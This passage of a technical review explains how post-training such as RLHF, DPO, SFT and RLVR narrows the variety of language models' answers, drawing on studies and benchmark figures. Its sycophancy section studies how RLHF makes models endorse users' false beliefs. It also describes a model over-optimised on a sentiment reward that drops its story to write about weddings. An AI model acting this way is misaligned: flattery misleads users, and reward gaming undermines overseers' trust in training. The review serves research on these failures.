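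Most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so the check can't rule out that the preferred answers were both better and more likely. The version of the paper submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, presents the same numbers as evidence that base models share people's preferences before any preference training. That explanation fits the numbers equally well.

### Why 0.57 can't go straight into γ

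The regression's α = 0.57 can't go directly into the formula for γ, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer and the regression used the average per token. With β = 0.1, ignoring this difference gives γ = 6.7. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total, which gives a γ of about 1.06. For two jokes of 20 tokens each, γ is about 1.3. No single conversion works for answers of different lengths. A whole answer's log-probability falls with nearly every token added, so the formula taken literally implies that raters favour short answers, which the regression didn't test.

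The rating scale is a further obstacle. HelpSteer has a rating for each answer, which Zhang and colleagues later converted into wins and losses. An answer's odds of getting a higher rating may differ from its odds of winning a direct comparison. β is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward model's scores, which developers may change.

A modest bias toward typical text can still have a large effect. If a reward model reproduced odds of 1.42 to 1 for an answer one standard deviation more typical, a target with β = 0.1 would raise those odds to the tenth power, or about 33 to 1. However, the regression doesn't provide a single exponent for calculating the size of the effect for every pair of answers.

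Part of the estimated α may reflect real fluency, which belongs in r_true. Garbled or rambling answers are both improbable under a base model and unhelpful to readers, and pairs matched on correctness can still differ in clarity and coherence. The target sharpens in the same way whatever the reason raters prefer probable text, but if α is mostly bias, training suppresses answers that were just as good, whereas if it is mostly fluency, many of the lost answers were worse.

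Zhang and colleagues write that typicality bias plays a central role in mode collapse. The algebra is sound given the assumed reward, and the correlation in HelpSteer is solid, but the step from there to mode collapse in real models is an inference. They did not run the direct test, which would be to train one model on ordinary preferences and another on preferences corrected for typicality, then compare the variety of their answers.

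### A score for one answer can't reward variety

Even if raters had no bias, the reward would still ignore variety because it scores each answer alone. The comparisons used to train it also miss variety. A rater who would be tired of the police report joke by the tenth telling sees it once, next to one alternative, and has no way to record that repetition would make it boring.

If the value of a set of answers is the sum of their individual scores, no choice of scores can represent a preference for variety. Suppose someone asks for two jokes and prefers one each of A and B to two copies of either. If r is a joke's score, preferring the mixture to two copies of A requires r(B) > r(A), and preferring it to two copies of B requires r(A) > r(B), which can't both be true.

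This is why, without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer, even when that answer wins by a tiny margin. In an example from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), raters split 51 to 49 between two answers, and the optimal policy gives only the first. The result is almost trivial, as the paper says, but it means that any spread in the target has to come from something other than the reward. In ordinary RLHF it comes from the KL penalty, which preserves only as much variety as the reference model had. The correction that Sinha and colleagues tested avoids this limit because it makes an answer's reward depend on the other answers in its group.

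### How a small majority takes over

Pooling many people's judgements also loses information about how strongly they disagree. A 60 to 40 split can mean that every rater is close to indifferent, or that two camps have strong, opposite preferences. The Bradley-Terry model assigns the same scores in both cases.

If 60% of raters choose A over B 95% of the time, and the other 40% choose A only 5% of the time, the pooled rate is 59%. That is wrong by 36 points for the larger group and 54 for the smaller. No other single figure can reduce both errors, because they always add up to at least 90 points. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) presents a general impossibility result of this kind for RLHF with a single reward, which Xiao and colleagues describe as a lower bound on the mismatch between one reward function and diverse preferences. The bound concerns how well a reward can represent people, and doesn't by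 itself determine how varied the trained model will be.

Xiao and colleagues argue that minority preferences can disappear even when the reward represents the raters' preferences perfectly. The odds in the target distribution are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds to the power 1/β. They match the raters' odds when β = 1 and the reference model gives both answers the same probability, but generally not otherwise. The table shows the probability the target distribution gives answer A when raters prefer it by 51 to 49.

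| β | Reference model gives A 50% | Reference model gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.001 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Lower in the table, a small β turns a two-point majority into near-total dominance. The top of the right-hand column shows the other route, in which the reference model's tendencies override the raters' preferences. Xiao and colleagues focus on this second route and call the extreme case, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences, "preference collapse". They prove that replacing KL with other divergences of the same family doesn't remove the reference model's influence.

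Their experiments support the theory less than they might seem to. With Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models, they sampled two responses to each prompt and computed how much of the pair's combined probability the reference model gave to the first. The shares clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. But the shares compare exact texts, so a lopsided share doesn't show that the model favors one opinion over another. A long response can be vastly less probable than a short one that makes the same point, and Xiao and colleagues suggest length as a possible cause of the lopsided shares.

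They also trained models with a modified penalty meant to reproduce the raters' proportions. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the penalty cut their measure of mismatch with the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57, but entropy also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79. So a model can match raters' preferences more closely while giving less varied answers. Matching raters also isn't always desirable. If 30% of raters prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, a model that matched them would give that answer 30% of the time.

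### Sycophancy as a test case

The same mechanism can amplify a trait that many different answers share. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They prove that agreeing answers are more likely under the target than under the reference model if and only if the average of e^(r/β) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. When the penalty is strong enough that training changes the model only slightly, a higher average reward for agreeing answers is sufficient. The theorem holds for any trait, so it would also apply to typicality.

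They then trace the gap in reward back to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, agreeing answers earn the higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of raters preferring them, averaged over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, are positive. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a negative average if raters strongly prefer a few of the correcting answers. Suppose one agreeing answer beats each of nine correcting answers 60% of the time but loses to a tenth, excellent one 99% of the time. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are about −0.1, so training with a strong penalty would make agreement slightly rarer.

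Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each prompt. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then had a model generate several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on those where correcting responses had.

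These results confirm the predicted direction, but they come mostly from selecting among finished answers, not from retraining a model on preferences with a known bias. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its SFT counterpart. This fits the theory, but that comparison alone can't separate the effect of the raters' bias from the effects of everything else that changed in training.

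## Which stage of training removes the variety

Models usually go through supervised fine-tuning before RLHF, so if an RLHF model is repetitive, RLHF isn't necessarily the cause. In 2022, researchers found severe mode collapse in one of OpenAI's models and blamed RLHF, then learned that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on that model.

### The case of text-davinci-002

text-davinci-002 was an instruction-following version of GPT-3. The original base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly when asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, with slightly more on 42. text-davinci-002 gave 97 by far the highest probability. It often answered the question "Are bugs real?" by explaining that there is no one answer, and it gave almost the same reply when asked whether AIs are real. If a user rewrote part of the reply and let the model continue, the new text usually still ended by leaving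 the question for each individual to decide. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became random words.

Some of the examples were weaker than they looked. In a later check, about 36% of sampled answers to "Are bugs real?" began with the evasive reply, and about 38% began with "Yes". Asking for a clear, concise answer raised the share of straightforward answers above 95%.

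OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Only the next version, text-davinci-003, went through reinforcement learning against a reward model. Until OpenAI published documentation clarifying this in late November 2022, RLHF seemed the obvious cause of the lost variety, because OpenAI had described InstructGPT as an RLHF model and listed text-davinci-002 among the InstructGPT models.

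Human preferences may still have played a part, since raters chose which outputs went into the training set. An OpenAI researcher said those outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If RLHF had already narrowed the answers of some of those earlier models, training text-davinci-002 to imitate them could have narrowed its answers too, though nobody outside OpenAI could check this.

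Researchers then ran similar tests on text-davinci-003. Its random numbers didn't cluster on 97, and across four prompts the base model wasn't consistently more varied than the two trained models. Another supposed symptom also appeared in the original davinci, which had no post-training. In a story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, davinci made the lawyer walk out in six of ten attempts at a low temperature, and text-davinci-002 repeatedly did the same.

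People who wrote poetry with these models, by contrast, could get varied verse out of text-davinci-002 with a little prompting, while text-davinci-003 kept writing the same cheerful lines. *Generative AI mode collapse* lists the refusal to write unrhymed poetry as a symptom and attributes the collapse to post-training in general, whether RLHF or instruction tuning.

The two sides were measuring different things. The random-number test measures the spread of a single token, but a model can have many possible words at every step and still end every story the same way. OpenAI researchers saw this when they trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model that scored how positive a text was. Whatever opening they gave it, the story ended at a wedding party. Usually the plot led there naturally, but at least once the model broke off its story and started an unrelated one about a wedding. This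 is an anecdote without published data, and the reward was a crude sentiment score, not a model of human comparisons. Still, it fits what the formula for the target distribution predicts when reward overwhelms the KL penalty, and a test of next-token entropy could easily miss this kind of narrowing.

O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured the spread of next-token predictions and the variety of finished outputs after each step of a controlled training pipeline. They found that SFT and the reward-based step affected the two measures differently, so researchers studying the same model could blame different stages depending on which measure they used.

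*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) analysed 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that mode collapse grew worse in successive versions of GPT-3. But OpenAI could have changed the data, the method and the starting model between versions, so comparing the finished models can't isolate the effect of any one training stage.

### Following one model through its training

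Identifying the stage that removes variety requires a copy of the model from every stage. The Allen Institute for AI released these copies and the training data for its open model family, Olmo 3. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 of the copies, each with about 7 billion parameters and descended from the same base model. They write that earlier work attributed the loss of variety to DPO in stories, to the reward step in creative tasks and to SFT in reasoning.

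Apart from the base model, the 13 models belong to three lines:

- Think, a reasoning line of three models. SFT used about 2.3 million worked solutions generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and then RLVR followed.
- Instruct, a line of three models that answer directly. It starts from the Think model after SFT and adds another round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples, without reasoning traces and from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. It then goes through DPO and RLVR too.
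- RL-Zero, six models that went straight from the base model to RLVR, with different rewards.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 on 15 tasks, including school mathematics, code, news summaries, stories and questions on contested topics. They removed any reasoning traces and mainly measured semantic diversity, the average distance in meaning between final answers to the same prompt.

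The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points, with the base model's diversity as 100.

| | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct, average of 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37 |
| Instruct, contested topics | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22 |
| Instruct, one-sentence news summaries | −37 | −44 | 0 | 18 |
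| Instruct, school mathematics | −39 | +21 | −37 | 45 |
| RL-Zero, average of six models | none | none | −7 | 93 |

SFT caused the largest average loss of variety in both full lines. In the Instruct line, DPO's average loss comes mostly from summaries, mathematics, factual questions and predicting what code will do. On stories and contested topics, where people have more reason to want variety, SFT removed five or six times as much as DPO. RLVR's average loss in the Instruct line is also a poor guide to most tasks, because more than half of it comes from school mathematics, where RLVR partly undid an increase in variety from DPO.

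By another measure, which estimates the number of distinct answers in a set of 16, the base model averaged about 3.4 and the finished Think and Instruct models about 1.8. On story prompts, the Think line's stories became more similar even as their wording became more varied. Its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so counting word sequences alone would have been misleading. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, still preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's about 97% of the time.

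### SFT can widen a model's answers as well

The Instruct line's 38-point loss at SFT is the net effect of two rounds. The first, which it shares with the Think line, removed 62 points, and the second, on the broader data, restored 24. So the same method narrowed the model on one dataset and widened it on another. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* similarly reports that some models start out more varied than the text they are supposed to match, and that fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's diversity to bring it closer to that text's.

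This fits the SFT objective, which pulls a model towards whatever its examples contain. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the Think line narrowed so sharply because only two models wrote the solutions it was trained on. They say its loss of variety at SFT was larger on all 15 tasks, but their breakdown shows two exceptions, a test of following formatting instructions and a set of real user requests.

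Two lines are too few to establish the cause. The Instruct data differ in content as well as in source, they leave out reasoning traces, and the three OpenAI models among their sources are a narrow range of teachers. The second round also retrained an already collapsed model, which may have different effects from training a base model on the same data. Both lines ended with about the same amount of variety, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affect when and how sharply variety disappears, but not how much remains at the end.

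Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, ran a cleaner test of the data explanation. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B to play tic-tac-toe and three variants of it. A solver can find every optimal move in these games, so the researchers knew which moves the model could choose between without playing worse. If a position has three optimal moves, for instance, a perfect player can choose each a third of the time, which gives an entropy of 1.10 nats.

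Their training sets covered the same positions and had the same number of rows, but some gave one optimal move per position and others gave all of them. The team then sampled eight moves in each of 200 positions per game. Models trained on single moves became more accurate but much less varied. When the training answers also included a written analysis, the models were almost deterministic, even in positions with several equally good moves. Much of the variety disappeared early in training, before accuracy was high, so better play doesn't fully explain the loss.

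Training on all the optimal moves preserved much more variety. With written analysis, it also gave similar accuracy on the training positions, but the model was often less accurate without the analysis. Board games have short answers and a complete list of the good ones, so the result may not carry over fully to stories. It shows, however, that narrow examples can cause collapse under SFT with the positions and the amount of training held constant.

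*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) also found that drawing model-written training data from several sources can limit the narrowing. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that as SFT improved success on a single attempt, success over many attempts fell quickly and did not recover under reinforcement learning. This matches the Think line, where SFT removed most of the variety and RLVR restored little of it.

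### Why DPO did more in one line than in the other

DPO removed 23 points of diversity in the Instruct line and 4 in the Think line. SFT had left the Think line with less diversity to lose, but this explains only part of the difference, because DPO also removed a smaller share of what remained, about 11% compared with 37% in the Instruct line.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model has collapsed, the chosen and rejected answers both lie close to its single mode, which makes DPO's updates small. The loss function supports this only in part. For each pair, the update is

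β × σ(−m) × [ ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) ]

where m is β times the difference in log ratios inside the DPO loss and ∇ gives the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. When DPO begins, the model is identical to its reference model, so m is zero and σ(−m) is one half for every pair, however narrow the model is. The update can still be small if the two answers are so alike that raising one and lowering the other nearly cancel out. However, DPO learns from pairs collected beforehand, so a narrower model doesn't necessarily mean more similar pairs. The Instruct line also had more pairs, about 260,000 against 200,000, including some that GPT models had judged, and this may account for part of the difference.

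### Separating lost mistakes from lost alternatives

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, and that loss of variety is harmless. To distinguish it from a loss of valid answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. If diversity falls overall but not among the correct answers, training has only removed errors. An equal fall among the correct answers means the model has lost valid alternatives.

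On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were:

| | All answers | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.172 | 0.135 |
| Finished Think model | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| Fall | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Here the fall is 0.121 across all answers and 0.085 when the wrong ones are left out, so about 70% of it remains. The comparison is not exact, because the right-hand column includes only problems the model solved at least twice, and there were fewer of these for the base model.

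Karouzos and colleagues estimate that real narrowing accounts for 83% of the lost variety on IFEval, which tests formatting instructions, 57 to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and under 10% on the coding tests MBPP and HumanEval, respectively. The same calculation using their figures for the finished models gives 62 to 65% for MBPP, so the exact shares are doubtful. The contrast between IFEval and HumanEval is more secure. On IFEval, most of the lost variety was among answers that followed the instructions, while on HumanEval nearly all of it came from removing programs that didn't work.

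Measuring the programs' structure instead of their text gives similar results on the two coding tests. Among correct programs, structural diversity fell from 0.59 in the base model to 0.53 in the finished Think model on HumanEval, and from 0.93 to 0.59 on MBPP.

Losing alternatives can hurt performance, though on HumanEval the effect was small. The finished Think model scored 88% on a single attempt and the finished Instruct model 81%, but after 16 attempts Instruct led by 98% to 96%, a difference of four problems out of 164. There is no checker for stories and contested topics, so this method can't measure how much of the variety lost there was worth keeping.

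### Reinforcement learning can narrow a model too

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of these runs changed the models very little. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, and the RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61%. GPT-4.1-mini chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time.

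In one run, longer training on code raised the model's success rate on HumanEval from under 20% to about 66%. Its overall diversity rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44, but the diversity of its correct programs fell from 0.12 to 0.07. This is a single run, and the base model had few correct programs to compare with, but the result suggests that overall diversity can hold steady while the answers that training rewards become less varied.

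Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, saw such narrowing more directly because they also controlled the pretraining. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on varying mixtures of general mathematical text and question-and-answer datasets. Reinforcement learning then amplified one way of answering from the mixture and collapsed the others. The models were small and the subject was mathematics, but they had no human preference training, so human raters can't have caused the narrowing.

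The result also fits the drift that Sinha and colleagues derived, in which the more common of two equally rewarded outcomes tends to become even more common while the other becomes rarer. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) likewise describes how models settle on a limited set of solutions during reinforcement learning and neglect other valid ones, and how their success over many attempts falls as training goes on.

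These findings are compatible with the small effects in the Think and Instruct lines, which had only 34% and 39% of the base model's diversity left when RLVR began. The loss at a given stage depends partly on how much diversity earlier stages left, so the table doesn't rank SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning by how much they narrow models in general.

### Part of the loss depends on the chat template

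Chat models receive each request inside a template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found that these templates significantly reduce variety in the meaning and topics of instruction-tuned models' answers. They compared the templates only with simpler prompts that steer the model without the full structure, and they used automated measures of variety.

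text-davinci-002 had shown something similar. Its random numbers were fairly even when the prompt imitated a session in the programming language Python, but much less so when the same code appeared inside a chat.

This makes it harder to attribute the loss of variety to a particular training stage. If researchers test a base model on plain text and its chat version inside a template, the difference combines the effects of training and the template. The template's effect also means that some of the variety is still in the model and a different format can bring it out. However, suppressing the Think models' reasoning, which also changes the format, did not generally restore the variety of their answers.

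### What this implies for RLHF

The Olmo 3 results provide little evidence about reinforcement learning from human preferences, because none of the models went through it. Their reinforcement learning stage used verifiable rewards instead of a reward model fitted to human ratings, so raters' preference for typical text could not directly affect the reward. It also had no KL penalty to keep the model's output probabilities close to those of its reference model.

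Karouzos and colleagues suggest that leaving out the penalty let the Think model rediscover answers that SFT and DPO had suppressed. The 4-point gain is consistent with that, but the Instruct line lost 5 points in the same unpenalized stage, and there was no run with a penalty for comparison. They also suggest that dropping the penalty could raise final diversity, citing RL-Zero. But RL-Zero also skipped SFT and DPO, which could explain its higher diversity instead.

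The DPO stage is the closest thing to RLHF in these models, because DPO has the same target distribution. The 23-point loss at this stage in the Instruct line shows that preference training can remove a lot of the variety that SFT leaves. It doesn't show how much human raters contribute, because most of the preference pairs came from Delta Learning, which builds them from weaker data, and GPT models judged some of the rest.

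Direct evidence on RLHF is mixed. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Kirk and others in which RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts. But when GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model against a reward model on chat prompts, they detected no fall in the number of distinct kinds of answer. RLHF can therefore narrow a model, as expected from its objective, but mode collapse can also happen without it. In both the Think and Instruct lines of Olmo 3, SFT removed more variety on average than DPO did, but only the Think line had lost most of the base model's variety before preference training began.

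## How narrow aligned models have become

Outsiders can't observe how most commercial models are trained, but they can send a finished model the same request many times and compare the answers.

### One-word answers from 105 models

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 96 short requests to 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, between July and early October 2026. Almost all the requests had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each request went to nearly every model eight times, at a requested temperature of 1 and with no system prompt. This produced 78,348 usable answers. Single words can be compared exactly, so the results don't depend on an embedding model or on another model's judgement.

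In the median category the top answer made up 58% of the total, and in 28 of the 96 categories it made up at least 80%. Oak accounted for 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer for 95% of the answers for tools. When the request was to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Dropping the one-word instruction made little difference in categories with a strong favourite, and oak still came first in 95% of replies.

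These shares combine two kinds of narrowness, a model repeating itself and different models agreeing. To measure agreement, Parikh takes each of a model's answers, finds its share among the other models' answers, and averages −log2 of that share, with a small correction for answers that no other model gave. The result is in bits, and each extra bit means the model's answers are half as common among the other models. Parikh also reports how many distinct answers a model gives per attempt, shown in the last column below as a number out of eight.

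| Model | Average surprisal (bits) | Answers other than the overall favourite | Distinct answers in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.30 | 73% | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.23 | 55% | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.98 | 43% | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.41 | 35% | 1.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.24 | 30% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.20 | 30% | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 21% | 1.2 |

The current assistants in the table score close to 1 in the last column, which is the score of a model that never varied its answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gives more unusual answers than GPT-6.1 Sol but repeats itself slightly more, so its favourite answers are different but no more numerous. Models also tend to share a second choice. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard.

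This much narrowing isn't inevitable. DeepSeek v3-0324 and v3.2 descend from the same base model, yet v3-0324 scores 1.61 bits and v3.2 scores 3.23, a difference Parikh attributes to training after the base model. At temperature 0 the gap shrinks from 1.62 bits to 0.55, so most of it comes from v3.2 sampling more widely. Parikh found no clear overall trend toward conformity in newer models after separating small models from large ones. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, but several of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models became less so.

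The scores apply to models as companies serve them, which differ somewhat from the models as training left them. For 47 of the 105 models, requesting temperature 0 had no visible effect. Among 25 models that let users turn off reasoning, average surprisal rose from 1.54 bits with the default settings to 2.10 bits without reasoning.

People might also say "oak" often, so Parikh compared the models with a study in which American students listed examples of each category around 2004, using each student's first example. Across 20 shared categories, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students', and only 31% of students named oak first. The comparison is fairer if each model counts once, as each student does. Counted this way, the effective number of answers on the 14 categories with full data was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

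The comparison is loose because the students made lists and the models gave single answers. The students were also a narrow group, and 66% of them named the United States as a country, while the models named it in 2 of 820 answers. But a more mixed group would probably have given more varied answers, so an unusually imaginative sample is unlikely to explain the gap.

Word frequency alone does not explain the models' answers either. "Potato" is more common than "carrot" in English text, but carrot made up 92% of the vegetables the models named and potato under 1%. Parikh calculated that if the models had chosen among the observed answers in proportion to word frequency, their most common answers would have had an average share of 12%. The actual share was 63%. In open models, the largest shift towards the shared answers came during supervised fine-tuning.

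### Longer answers need a baseline

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how uniform models' longer answers, such as stories, slogans and advice, have become. The researchers sampled 50 answers from more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. They converted the answers to embeddings and measured their cosine similarity, which is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. For the 25 models they report in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82.

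Some of the overlap between models was word for word. Two Qwen models returned the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several identical phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report that answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, which they describe only as a reference for the scale. This does not establish that 0.8 is high for answers to the same request. Such answers share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they would score far above 0.2 even if their ideas had nothing in common.

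Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter baseline from Jiang and colleagues' data. They grouped the answers to each request by idea, using embedding clusters in one analysis and a language model's labels in another, and measured the similarity only between answers that expressed different ideas. The median was 0.72 with the clusters and 0.70 with the labels. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the same-prompt pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured under a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do converge, but much of the apparent convergence comes from answering the same request.

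The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the answers from 25 models form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model record what each answer compared time to. Of the answers from 43 models that the original team shared, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving, so there was one mode with a long tail. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 answers from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of these used a river. Among the 617 that committed to one metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86.

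They also tried eleven other topics, including love, travel and the Internet, and the metaphors for time were among the least varied, so the example makes metaphors look more uniform than they generally are. It also can't show that models are less varied than people, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity and there is no baseline of human answers to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but didn't use it as a baseline because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

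### Comparisons with people and with base models

NoveltyBench, a 2025 benchmark, gave 20 leading models requests that have many good answers and counted the distinct answers each produced. The models showed less variety than human writers. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family, a result that Parikh compares with the decline across releases.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares base models with their aligned versions on tasks where being predictable is a clear disadvantage: producing random numbers, playing rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, and writing poems. The aligned models favoured the number 7 and became almost fully predictable in some game positions, which an opponent could exploit. Their poems tended to be pleasant but less original.

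Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, asked whether repeated samples from one model can stand in for a group of different people. They tested ten open models, including versions with and without preference training. In one task, human participants had twice picked, from 88 options, the colour they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". Comparing each person's two answers helps separate individual inconsistency from disagreement between people.

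In the colour task, no model came near the human figure of 15.82 for differences between individuals. Models trained on human or AI preferences scored about the same as counterparts without that training, or lower, except for the Gemma models when the researchers varied the temperature. In the other task, which asked questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch, a few models without preference training reached the human level. Comparing related versions of a model gives better evidence about preference training than ranking unrelated commercial models. But the base models also fell short on colours, so preference training can't explain the whole gap between models and people.

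In a comparison first released in 2023, Kirk and colleagues found less variety after RLHF, but the RLHF models performed better than SFT models on inputs unlike those they had trained on. Making a model more reliable may therefore involve losing some variety, so it is important to know what kind is lost.

### Reasoning: better on the first attempt, worse over hundreds

The trade-off is easier to see in mathematics because a program can check the answers. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning raised pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, but that the base model could overtake the trained one when both had many attempts. They concluded that this training doesn't extend a model's reasoning beyond what the base model could already do.

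In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reproduced the pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within k attempts, before and after training with GRPO. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems, and AIME 2025 is a harder set of 30.

| Attempts (k) | MATH-500, base | MATH-500, trained | AIME 2025, base | AIME 2025, trained |
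|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 83.8 | 84.6 | 16.0 | 19.1 |
| 8 | 88.2 | 86.6 | 20.9 | 22.6 |
| 16 | 90.8 | 88.3 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
| 256 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 53.3 | 46.7 |

The base model moves ahead by the eighth attempt on MATH-500 and around the sixteenth on AIME, though at 256 attempts on AIME it leads by only two problems. On two other benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, GRPO and a simpler training method also ended below the base model. At 256 attempts, the simpler method scored 9.8 and 8.5 points lower than the base model, respectively.

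An invented example shows how both changes can happen together. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is nearly 100%. If training raises the success rate to 60% on five of the problems and cuts it to zero on the other five, pass@1 rises to 30% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

Chen and colleagues trace the decline to the problems that training spends its updates on. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the benefit of raising p slightly, as measured by pass@k, is

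k × (1 − p)^(k−1)

For k = 256, this is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10^−13 when p is 1/8. Training typically samples eight answers per problem, so a single correct one suggests that p is around 1/8 and that raising it further would barely improve pass@256. In what the paper calls overtraining, ordinary training keeps updating the model on that problem anyway, making its most common solutions even more common.

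One success in eight attempts is weak evidence about p. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 4% chance of producing one, and its pass@256 is only 72%. To account for this, Chen and colleagues treat every value of p as equally likely at first, then update on the eight results. Problems with no success still account for about 97% of the expected benefit. Treating all values as equally likely at first may understate what is left to gain on hard problems with one success, since many hard problems have success rates close to zero.

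The training runs support the explanation. Between the fifth and twentieth passes over the data, average pass@1 on OlympiadBench and MinervaMath rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training only on problems the model failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. These updates had no correct answer to reward, so they only made the sampled wrong answers less likely. Pass@256 tended to fall when the model trained only on problems it already solved more often.

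During ordinary training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more stopped being solvable. The total can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new problems, so a fall doesn't prove Yue and colleagues' inference that it learned to solve none. Chen and colleagues think part of the gain in pass@1 comes from learning to present the answer in the form that the checker expects, rather than from better reasoning. Their evidence comes from 7-billion-parameter models and a single training set.

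### Different solutions or different wording?

pass@k shows whether extra attempts help, but not whether the solutions differ. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, gave 17 annotators 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems. The annotators judged whether the two solutions in a pair used a different mathematical tool, a different setup or a different point of view. Two annotators labelled each pair, and they agreed on 80% of them.

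Word overlap and embeddings, two common ways to measure similarity, were often inaccurate measures of how varied the solutions were. Solutions to the same problem share a lot of text even when their methods differ, because they all restate the question and format the answer in the same way. A reworded solution could also score as less similar to the original than a solution that used a different method. The measures could distinguish one approach from several, but were much less reliable at distinguishing two from three.

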